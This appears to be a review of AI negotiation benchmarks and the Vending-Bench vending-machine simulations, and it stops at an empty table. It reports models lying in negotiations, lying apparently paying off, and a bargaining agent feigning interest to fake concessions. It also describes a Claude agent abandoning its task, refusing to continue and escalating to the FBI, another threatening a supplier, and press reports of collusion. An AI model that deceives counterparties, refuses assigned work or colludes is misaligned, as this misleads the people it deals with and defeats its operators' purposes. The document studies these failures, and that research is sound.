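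In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained models to divide up bundles of items through conversation, as Bergemann and colleagues recount. Park and colleagues include that system in their survey of AI deception because it learned to feign interest in items it did not value, so that it could later give them up as though making a concession.

### Business-school cases

For PieArena, Zhu and colleagues screened 326 models and kept 13. One screening test was a negotiation with no possible deal, which a model passed only if it walked away every time. The buyer wants a site with no restriction on its use, and the owner will sell only if its present use continues. Their price limits overlap, so a careless negotiator might keep haggling, but no price can settle their disagreement about use.

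The main cases include a contractor's quote, the sale of a small property, two job offers and a licence for an invention. In the licence case, the inventor thinks regulators will probably approve the invention, but the firm doubts it. A bonus payable on approval is therefore worth more to the inventor than the firm expects to pay, so both can gain by including one in the deal.

The researchers paired negotiators in three ways. In mirror-play, two copies of one model negotiate, which tests how much value they can create together. In cross-play, different models negotiate, which tests how much value each can claim. In the remaining games, people negotiate against GPT-5.

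#### Copies, with and without a scaffold

The measure for mirror-play on one of the job offers is efficiency, the total gain as a proportion of the largest total possible. (The bicycle deal without delivery has an efficiency of 60/75, or 80%.) Twenty-three pairs of business students averaged 87.4%. The table shows results for some of the models on their own and with the two-module scaffold.

| Model | Efficiency alone | Efficiency with scaffold | Verified deals in 20 runs, alone and with scaffold |
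|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 19 and 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | 94.8% | 20 and 18 |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% | 19 and 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% | 18 and 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% | 19 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% | 20 and 12 |

Without the scaffold, three models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. With it, five did better and none did significantly worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that scaffolding helps weak models a lot and barely changes the strongest.

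The last column complicates this conclusion because the averages exclude runs without a verified agreement. If those runs count as zero, the scaffold lowers Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75% to 52% and Grok 3 from 81% to 72%, but still raises Claude Opus 4.5 from 76% to 90%. Counting them as zero may be too harsh, since in some runs the two sides may have reached a deal but recorded it inconsistently. Still, a firm using the scaffolded Gemini model would care about the eight runs that produced no usable contract.

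#### Models against each other

The cross-play ranking gives each model a skill score and estimates the share it should take from a given opponent:

expected share of model i = logistic(θᵢ − θⱼ + speaking order + role)

Here θᵢ and θⱼ are the skills of the two models, the last two terms correct for who speaks first and which role each model plays, and the logistic function turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. If the sum is zero, the expected share is one half. Without the scaffold, GPT-5 ranks highest and ERNIE 4.5 lowest, with a difference in skill of about 0.58, so GPT-5 should take around 64% of the surplus when the two negotiate.

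A single ranking also hides large differences between tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 came first of the 13 on the cases with several issues and eleventh on the contractor's quote, where only the price is negotiable. GPT-5 was far ahead on the quote and fourth on the other cases, where the leading models were hard to tell apart. Despite Opus 4.5's first place, two copies of it created less value than the students did. It seems to have been better at claiming value from other models than at creating it with a copy of itself.

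#### People against GPT-5

In the property sale, students played the seller and GPT-5 the buyer. Over 68 sessions, balanced for who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had the scaffold, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. Its lead was significant with and without the scaffold, which made no detectable difference. In a job negotiation with several issues, where GPT-5 always had the scaffold, the students took 53.8% over 40 sessions, a lead that could be due to chance. The students had just received coaching on that type of problem, at the end of a full negotiation course.

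The job result is more trustworthy because students and GPT-5 took turns as recruiter and candidate. In the property sale, GPT-5 was always the buyer, and roles can matter a great deal. In the contractor case, which is also about price alone, Zhu and colleagues estimate a role effect that would give one side about 62% of the surplus when two equally skilled models negotiate. A similar advantage could account for most of GPT-5's lead over the students in the property sale. The two experiments do support the conclusion that GPT-5 could negotiate competitively against people with a semester of training, at least in a short written exercise with fixed payoffs.

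#### Lies and arithmetic

PieArena also used a separate language model, which didn't know which models were negotiating, to judge whether they lied. In cross-play without the scaffold, lie rates ranged from 11.3% for Grok 4 to 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. They were often higher when only the price was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% in the cases with several issues to 50.4% in the contractor case, and o4-mini's from 6.4% to 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over one number depends on claims the other side can't check, such as costs, urgency or a better quote elsewhere.

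Models that lied more did slightly better. Across 3,270 deals covering several issues, a model that lied more than its opponent by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) took 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. A model whose reputation the judge rated one standard deviation better than its opponent's took 1.8 points less. These are correlations, and the exercise probably overstates the benefit of lying, because every negotiation starts afresh and a bad reputation has no later consequences. Grok 4 was also competitive with a low lie rate, so models did not need to lie often to do well.

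The arithmetic measure tests whether a model adds up the value of a package correctly. Newer models were much more accurate. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, up from 5.4% for GPT-4.1, and Grok 4 was right 93.5% of the time, up from 15.3% for Grok 3. Yet Grok 3 and Grok 4 were nearly level in the overall cross-play ranking, so the ranking alone would not have revealed this improvement. The scaffold made some weaker models worse at arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 80.0% to 56.8%, possibly because the extra notes gave it more to keep track of.

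### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the other side's priorities helps a model negotiate. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle, including the price, delivery date, interior and warranty. Each side's priorities were drawn at random. In some games the researchers gave the buyer, the seller or both a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They ran 100 games in each condition.

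Sellers showed no benefit from knowing the buyer's preferences, even though a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior can offer it in return for a higher price. When only the seller was informed, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is a party's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal. The proportion of games without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. Judging by the published margins of error, the seller's loss might be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is unlikely to be. Informing only the buyer made almost no difference to either side.

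The model had understood the information. Its written reasoning, which the researchers logged at every turn, named the other side's priorities early and for the most part correctly. To find out what went wrong afterwards, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the one before it and calculated two quantities:

concession = Σ max(0, d_f · Δ_f)

own gain = (1/K) · Σ sign(θₖ) · Δₖ

- Δ is the change in a term from one offer to the next.
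- d_f is +1 or −1, depending on whether the agent believes the other side wants more or less of term f. The first sum runs over the terms that the agent's reasoning mentions.
- θₖ is the weight that the agent itself puts on term k, and the second sum runs over its K most important terms.

A skilled trader should gain something on the turns when it makes a concession. In these games, the side making a concession typically gained close to nothing or lost value on that turn, and the side with extra information tended to get the least in return. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got its way in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave in on the model or the interior did not make up the loss on price. On average, the price in those deals differed by less than $1,000 from the price in deals where the buyer gave in.

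The final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price. This is anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later ones towards it, which is well known in people.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried a template as a remedy. Before every offer, it made both agents state what they would give and what they wanted in return. The individual offers looked more sensible, but the deals were no more efficient, and among informed agents the share of games without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

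This seems to contradict PieArena, where a scaffold with a similar purpose improved many models' deals. Differences in design could explain this. PieArena's scaffold plans goals and tactics for each round, whereas the template asks for a single exchange. The models also differ, although a replication with DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the car results are not peculiar to Qwen. The results also conflict less over creating value than they first appear to. When both sides in the car negotiations knew each other's priorities, their deals moved closer to the efficient limit and their combined gain rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148. But negotiators could not turn this knowledge into an advantage for themselves.

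Predicting others and bargaining are therefore separate skills, at least in these models, which can describe an opponent accurately and still make needless concessions.

### Opening high and coming down

Other models do press an advantage. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament in which five models bargained over the prices of 600 products. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The agents sent messages freely but made and accepted offers through separate commands, so the terms of each agreement were unambiguous. For 200 of the products, no price would have benefited both sides.

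| Model | Share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

DeepSeek-V3, the fifth model, took 35.1% as buyer and 49.6% as seller. Sellers usually did better because they posted the first price. OpenAI's o3 exploited this most, opening on average at 3.04 times its reservation price, compared with about twice for the others. If it were selling the bicycle with a $40 minimum, it would have asked for about $122, more than the buyer could pay, and then lowered its price quickly. As a buyer, it raised its offers more slowly than any other model. It still closed more deals than any other model in both roles.

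Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite style as a buyer. It conceded fastest and ended negotiations soonest. It had the lowest share and, despite these concessions, the lowest deal rate.

When no deal could meet both sides' limits, o3 as the buyer pushed some sellers into accepting too little. GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these negotiations with o3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. o3 almost never broke its own limit. The sellers' lapses are the simplest kind of failure to resist manipulation, because each seller's instructions stated its minimum and forbade deals below it.

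Every agent's instructions also included expert advice, such as opening aggressively and making each concession smaller than the last. The tournament therefore partly measures how well each model carried out a strategy that people had supplied, and it can't show that o3 would have found the strategy alone. Going first also doesn't help in every setting. In PieArena's contractor case, the side that spoke first did slightly worse, perhaps because speaking first there didn't commit anyone to a number.

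### What training changes

Training, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 and received rewards based on their results, a method known as reinforcement learning.

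Imitation made the models tougher bargainers. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share of the surplus rose from 32.5% to 60.6% as a seller and from 22.4% to 40.8% as a buyer. Its deal rate as a buyer also rose, from 53.5% to about 70%, because it had been so weak in that role before. In most other pairings the deal rate fell. As a seller, the larger model closed 97.3% of possible deals before imitation and 49.3% after, and it earned less overall. Even if it had taken 68% of the surplus, the highest share that sellers reached in any price range after imitation, it would have earned less from half the deals than it had by taking 39.4% of nearly all of them.

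Reinforcement learning undid most of this. The larger model's deal rate as a seller recovered to 99.0%, and its share sank back to 40.2%. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which combined four parts:

R = 0.5 · parsing + 0.5 · execution + 0.5 · consistency + surplus share

The first two parts reward commands that the software can read and run, and the third penalises an agent for accepting or proposing terms worse than ones already rejected. The last part is zero if there is no deal or if the agent accepts a deal at a loss. Training therefore encourages the model to close deals but does not directly discourage bad ones. The smaller model sold at a loss in 4% of the impossible negotiations with GPT-4.1 before training, in 0.5% after imitation, and in 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, an opponent it had not practised with, it did so in 6.5% after reinforcement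 learning.

#### Larger models and bigger steps

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) compared four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers. They trained only the sellers, in negotiations over seven to ten terms, and then tested each one in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. A deal scores between 0 and 1 based on its value to the seller, and a failure to agree scores −0.3.

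They also varied the learning rate, which sets how strongly each round of practice alters the model.

| Model size (parameters) | Gain over untrained model, original rate | Gain, tripled rate | Final score, tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | +0.001 | +0.037 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | +0.023 | +0.089 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | +0.063 | +0.076 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | +0.078 | +0.080 | 0.623 |

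At the original rate, the gains rise steadily with model size, and the smallest model appears unable to learn to bargain. At the tripled rate, the smallest model improves, and the 4.5-billion-parameter model gains the most. Testing only the original rate would have led to the wrong conclusion about what small models can learn. The study can't establish a general rule for how gains change with size, because each version had only one training run and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones.

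As sellers, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504, both below the trained 12-billion-parameter model. That model had already scored 0.525 before any training, which suggests that the two frontier models, given only a prompt, did not play this game especially well.

The larger models mostly learned to claim value. At the original rate, the buyer's loss equaled 88% of the 12-billion seller's gain and 93% of the 31-billion seller's, and the combined total did not detectably grow. At the tripled rate, about half of the gain came from the buyer, and the total grew. The larger models also began to state their terms in the opening message. The 31-billion model did this in 26.0% of negotiations before training and in 99.7% after training at the tripled rate. This is consistent with the anchoring in the car negotiations, but Tabacof and Joglekar did not test whether the openings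 caused the gains.

At a still higher rate, ten times the original, the smallest model gained 0.050 overall, mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the buyers the model had trained with. In 91.6% of its messages, the buyer saw stray fragments of computer code. The model had partly learned to beat one kind of opponent, so its higher average score overstates how much its negotiating improved.

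### Programs built to bargain

Software that negotiates is much older than language models, and some of it is very simple. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) describes a strategy called MiCRO that neither learns nor models its opponent. It still outperformed the strongest entrants from four editions of an annual competition for negotiating programs, by exploiting regularities in the competition's scenarios. A high score in a bargaining test can therefore come from a fixed routine that suits the test. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that they did not compare their sellers with such a routine.

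de Avila-Armenta and colleagues built nine kinds of negotiating program for a simulated freight market, where shippers and carriers settle the price of a load. Some follow fixed rules, some search or calculate the offer with the best expected result, and some learned from examples or from practice. Every shipper bargains with every carrier at once, with six turns each. A matching procedure then pairs them off, with shippers preferring the cheapest price they have agreed and carriers the highest, so a program can make a deal and still lose the business to a rival.

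Nine language models went through the same trial. They did significantly worse than the two strongest programs, one that optimises its offers and one that learned by imitation, in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. But these models were small by the standards of 2026, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and ran on a single workstation. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, secured a match only 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding the 90-second limit on its answers. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters earned the highest average profit of any shipper, although the lead was not statistically significant. The trial also reduces bargaining to a series of prices, so the models could not benefit from whatever advantage language gives them. The results are good evidence that a small general-purpose model is a poor substitute for a purpose-built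 program in a narrow market, but they do not show how the leading models would do.

Competition also caused trouble for other negotiators. One of the purpose-built programs, trained in isolated negotiations, did better as a carrier than all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but its match rate fell from 62% to 16% when shippers were scarce. Liu and colleagues found a milder decline among language models in AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks such as renting a flat or ordering a taxi, in which agents must read product pictures and settle several terms. The models' average score was 5.7 points out of 100 lower in markets with several buyers and sellers than in negotiations with one of each.

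The best model in those tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 out of 100. This score is not directly comparable with the 95% efficiency of some models in PieArena, because AgenticPay gives disproportionate credit to deals with a high combined value and also rewards speed. According to Liu and colleagues, the models agreed readily and wrote fluently. They lost points because they failed to discover what the other side wanted and settled for contracts that left value unclaimed by either party.

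## Why early agents broke down running a simulated vending machine

Bargaining exercises end after a few messages, so they can't show whether an agent keeps acting sensibly for months. Vending-Bench, the first of the simulated businesses, tests this. In a 2026 talk, Petersson recalled that he and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, had the idea in 2024, when most tests of language models consisted of single questions. They doubted that a model could run a business, so they chose a very simple one. Their results, from February 2025, cover nine models that newer ones have overtaken, and Andon Labs has replaced the simulation with a year-long version. The early runs still matter because they show in detail how an agent can ruin an easy business even without an opponent.

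### The simulator

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a machine with twelve slots. It finds wholesalers through a search engine and emails them. If a wholesaler is a real company, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes its reply the next day, using real information about the company. To place an order, the agent must state the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number for the supplier to charge. The goods reach a storage room a few days later, and the agent gets an email when they arrive.

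The agent can't sell stock from storage or carry it to the machine, so it has to instruct a sub-agent, a second program that stands in for a human worker or a robot. The sub-agent can fill the machine, collect the cash, set prices and report what is left in the slots. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what customers bought. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is net worth, meaning all cash, including any still in the machine, plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

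At each step, the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. It can save older information in a notepad, a table of labelled entries or a database it can search by meaning.

Once a day, the simulator works out how many units of each product customers buy. Petersson describes the calculation in words and gives no equation. The simplest way to write it down is

sales = B · [1 + ε · (p − r)/r] · D · M · W · V + noise

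- B is the product's base sales, the number of units it sells on an ordinary day at its usual price.
- p is the agent's price, and r is the reference price, which customers regard as normal.
- ε is the price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1% rise in price. It is normally negative.
- D, M and W adjust for the day of the week, the month and the weather.
- V adjusts for variety. It rewards a good range of products and can cut sales by up to half if there are too many.

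GPT-4o sets B, r and ε once for each product. The simulator rounds the result and keeps sales between zero and the stock in the machine.

In an example with invented figures, a canned drink has base sales of 8, a reference price of $2.50 and an elasticity of −1.5, and the agent charges $3. The price is 20% above the reference, so sales fall by 30%, to 5.6 cans. On a warm Saturday in June, with D at 1.2 and M and W at 1.1 each, they rise to 8.1. A slightly crowded machine, with V at 0.9, brings them down to 7.3. If the noise adds 0.4, the total is 7.7, which rounds to 8 cans. At a wholesale price of $1.20, the profit is $14.40. At $2.50 the machine would have sold 11 cans for a profit of $14.30, so the higher price makes almost no difference to profit, whereas an empty slot would earn nothing at either price.

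Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoVend* that outsiders cannot check the exact formula because the simulator is not open source. Their own vending simulation has a published demand equation, which they fitted partly to six months of sales from real machines.

### Results

Petersson planned five runs for each model. One person also did the job once, working for five hours through a chat interface with no prior knowledge of the task.

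| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold | Mean days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 | 0 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 | 0 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 | 344 | 67 (end of run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 | 0 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 | 65 | 71 |
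| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 | 0 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 | 108 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 | 118 | 25 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more on average than the person did. But every model, Sonnet included, had at least one run that ended with less than its starting $500.

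Each model's average combines very different runs. Sonnet's mean net worth was $2,218, but it increased its net worth in three of its five runs. The other two must have ended between $476, its worst result, and $500, so the three successful runs averaged about $3,375. By the same arithmetic, o3-mini's four successful runs averaged about $1,040. Gemini 1.5 Flash ranks in the middle of the table because of a single good run, while its other four failed within days without a sale.

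For anyone considering giving an agent a business to run, this spread matters more than the ranking. An owner with one machine gets one run, and Sonnet's runs were nearly as likely to fail as to succeed. o3-mini made less money but failed less often, so a cautious owner might well prefer it. The ranking is also unstable with so few runs. One more breakdown could have reordered the middle of the table, where three models finished within about $22 of each other.

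*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of an agent's outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If any gain in net worth counts as a success, Sonnet scores 0.04 and o3-mini 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency on two other tests had improved little across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

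The human result is a weak baseline. A single run can't show how much people's results vary, although the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely in any number of attempts. The run also lasted only 67 days, and the business was still making sales when it ended. A simple program would have been a useful second baseline. Shi and colleagues included one in AutoVend, where an agent runs 20 machines for 180 days. Four of the five models they tested in 2026 earned less than this program, which followed fixed stock-control rules. Running 20 machines is harder than running one, but the result suggests that outperforming one beginner is little evidence of business skill.

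### Good runs

In its most profitable run, Sonnet tracked how much of each product remained, how fast each sold and which sold best. It noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the person never discovered. It followed much the same routine throughout, whereas o3-mini spent long periods only waiting for the next day.

Even in this run, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage, so its wealth built up as unsold stock. It also wrote a long summary in its notepad every day but never read any of them. Of all the runs by the two leading models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and that was a different Sonnet run.

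### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most breakdowns started with the same small mistake about when an order would arrive. The supplier's confirmation gave an expected arrival date, and the agent assumed that the goods were there when that day began, although they might not arrive until later. In the morning it told the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error because the goods were not in storage. Waiting for the arrival email or checking storage again in the afternoon would have solved the problem.

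In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent mistook the error for a system failure. It also mistakenly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the rule concerned ten days of unpaid fees. By its own later count it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for 238 days. But it searched for emergency contacts and wrote to an executive team that did not exist. About a quarter of the way through its 1,076 messages, having never managed to stock the machine, it announced that it was closing the business.

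The simulator has no procedure for closing a business, so it went on charging $2 a day. The agent believed the business had shut down and interpreted the next fee as an unauthorised charge. It complained to "all departments", then wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an automated financial crime. When the simulator sent its standard reminder to continue the mission, the agent refused, replying that the business was dead and that "this is now solely a law enforcement matter". In later messages it imitated entries in a federal crime database, put the stolen funds at $24, and declared the business physically non-existent, before sending a final message that was blank.

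Most of these steps up to the letter to the FBI make sense if one accepts the agent's premises, since someone whose closed account keeps losing money should report it. The agent's mistake was never checking whether the goods had arrived.

The episode became the best-known result of the study. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that the emails never went out. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests Claude, told CBS News that the agent had "a sense of moral responsibility". The missed delivery is a simpler explanation, and it also accounts for breakdowns in which no agent appealed to the law.

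#### Other breakdowns

In another failed run, Sonnet attributed poor sales to the machine's location and began researching permits for a new site, but the actual problem was that it had not worked out how to stock the machine. o3-mini's worst run began with the usual mistake about a delivery. The agent later stopped issuing commands in the required format and wrote only that it was moving on to the next day, repeating this for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

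Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before an order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, even though the goods were in storage for most of that time. It first threatened legal action with 30 days' notice and eventually cut the notice to one second, while its demand grew to $30,926.50 over goods worth $272.50.

Agents occasionally recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure early on and produced nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Then, while writing a story about itself, it reread an old delivery email and inferred from the date that the goods had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine. It had the machine filled and made some sales.

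Financial pressure does not explain the failures either. When Petersson removed the daily fee in a test with GPT-4o mini, the agent sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day.

These agents all had the skills for the job. In its good runs, Sonnet found suppliers, placed orders and set profitable prices, and it had the same tasks and tools in its bad runs. But the leading models of 2024–25 could not do easy things consistently, especially recheck a belief when events contradicted it. Weaker models also had more basic trouble, and some could not always place an order.

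### Did the agents run out of memory?

Memory could cause breakdowns in two ways. Models tend to perform worse as their input grows, and an agent that sees only its latest 30,000 tokens can no longer access older facts. Petersson looked for signs of either by comparing the day each model's context window filled with the day its sales stopped. Sonnet's window was full by day 51 on average, but it kept selling until day 102. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, before its window filled on day 32. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

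That correlation is fragile, rising to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose mean and worst results are identical and may come from a single run. Even a high correlation would be weak evidence, because a model that gets through more simulated days per message will tend to reach both dates later.

Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their window had filled, when their input was no longer growing. That input was also short for these models, which could accept between 100,000 and 2 million tokens. Growing input therefore can't be the whole explanation. The timing alone doesn't rule out forgetting, however, since that begins only once the window is full.

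A second experiment tested whether the agents failed because they forgot things. Petersson gave GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. If lost information had caused the breakdowns, more memory should have helped. The agents with smaller windows did not use their note-taking tools more, either. The experiment covered one small model with five runs per setting, so it does not settle the question for the other models. Petersson concludes in the paper's summary that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits, but claims in the main text only that growing input cannot be the sole cause. The evidence better supports the narrower claim, though the individual cases favour the broader one, since the agents misread recent emails more often than they forgot old ones.

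### Why one mistake lasted so long

Any agent will make a mistake given enough steps, but these agents rarely recovered from theirs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested one possible reason under controlled conditions. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as the words came in, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. They then altered the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got the next addition wrong, even though the researchers judged each addition separately from the total before it. Larger models did better with a long, correct record but not with a faulty one.

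This fits the vending runs well. After Sonnet declared a system failure, its own alarmed messages came to fill much of its input, and each new message was similarly alarmed. Sinha and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models escaped the effect if they reasoned before answering. But o3-mini, which also reasons before answering, repeated the same malformed command for 1,300 messages, so reasoning did not always prevent such failures in long runs.

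*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) showed how long a single false value can persist. A small model, Qwen3-8B, kept a ledger and numbered each entry. Partway through, Serval added ten to one of the numbers in the model's record. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number. When every later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps, again in all 20 runs. The vending agents were not given correct values in this way, because the simulator's reminder contained only an instruction to continue. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered because of a fact from outside its own account of events, the date on an email.

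Haiku's feud with its supplier also resembles a pattern in *The Memory Curse* (2026), which tested agents in games where they benefit from cooperating but are each tempted to cheat. It found that longer histories often trapped agents in cycles of retaliation, mainly because hostile content accumulated rather than because of the length itself.

Poor memory can still seriously impair an agent. *T1* (2026), a study of training agents for long computer tasks, describes a compaction fault that made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail. The agents then repeated finished work, and the average task grew from 22 turns to 30. *CEO-Bench* (2026), a business simulation lasting 500 days, found that ready-made scaffolds did not manage context reliably enough, so it uses its own. This scaffold erases the agent's action history at the start of each simulated week and keeps only the agent's instructions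 and an editable memory file. Such a reset would have removed Haiku's 77 days of complaints from its context unless Haiku had copied them into the file.

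## How results on the year-long business simulation have changed

In the original simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost money in two of its five runs, although nobody was trying to cheat it. Andon Labs made the job harder in November 2025 with Vending-Bench 2, where some of the agent's business partners are dishonest and others unreliable. The best average balance has tripled in the year since, but several new models earned less than the ones they replaced, and one fell for frauds that its predecessor had mostly avoided.

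### A harder year

The agent's instructions name it Charles Paxton and put it in charge of a vending machine on a San Francisco street. The agent has $500 and a year to make as much money as it can, without help from the company it works for. The basic work and the $2 daily fee are the same as in the first version.

The biggest change is in the people the agent deals with. Some suppliers are dishonest, and even the honest ones charge as much as they can get, so an agent that never haggles will overpay. Deliveries can arrive late. A supplier that has been reliable for months can go out of business, and an agent with no alternative may run out of stock. Customers can write at any time to demand refunds. Andon Labs based these complications on its experience with real vending machines.

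The first version mainly tested coherence. The second also tests bargaining and resistance to manipulation, because an agent that keeps perfect records all year can still lose its money to fraud or overpay for stock.

Andon Labs also gave the agents better planning tools, including a proper note-taking system and reminders, and simplified the score, which is now just the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock no longer counts, and the instructions tell the agent so. An agent with $4,000 in the bank and $3,000 worth of crisps in storage scores $4,000, so it has to run down its stock as the year ends. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most profitable run in the first version would have scored much lower under this rule.

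The published score is the average of five runs. Andon Labs' leaderboard can also show the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a model ended one run with $2,000 and another with $18,000, its ordinary average would be $10,000 but its geometric mean only $6,000.

### The record scores

| Record holder | Date | Average balance | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 | |
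| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By May 2026 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By mid-November 2026 | $16,484 | |

The four scores with margins come from Andon Labs' leaderboard in late September 2026, and the two for Gemini models come from news reports. The latest record appears in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. This report is second-hand, but its figure for GPT-6 Astra matches the leaderboard to the cent, so the outlet probably copied both numbers from a later edition of the leaderboard.

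Each model was run only five times, so the scores have wide margins of error. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, far less than the uncertainty in either score, so it is unclear from these runs which manages the business better. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of $970 over GPT-6 Astra is also smaller than Astra's margin of error. The gains from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and from Opus 5 to Astra are more convincing because the ranges do not overlap.

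Much of the improvement seems to come from buying well. Sherwood News' *gemini 3 is insanely good at visual reasoning* quotes Andon Labs' explanation that Gemini 3 Pro set the first record because it had a good estimate of wholesale prices and kept negotiating or searching until it found a reasonable offer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, tested at about the same time, was too trusting. It paid one supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it also paid $2.40 a can for soda and $6 for energy drinks, which left little room for profit. Andon Labs finds that the leading models get good prices from suppliers and keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas many of the agents in the first version stopped working.

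Some press reports mistakenly present these scores as results from Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes Opus 5 running a machine against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and gives its average balance as $11,182, but the leaderboard lists that figure for the single-player version. The distinction between versions matters because rivals at the same location take customers from one another. When Andon Labs tested GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, the model averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 in competition.

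The ranking leaves out the fees for using each model. A year in the simulation costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, compared with $810 with Astra and $476 with Claude Opus 5.5. An owner who paid those fees out of the year's gain would keep about $14,200 with Astra and $13,800 with Sol, so the gap would shrink from more than $1,000 to less than $400.

### Models that did worse than their predecessors

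The list of records omits every model that fell short of the previous best. The table below shows successive models from OpenAI (GPT), xAI (Grok) and Anthropic (two Claude series), in that order.

| Series | Average balances, oldest model first |
|---|---|
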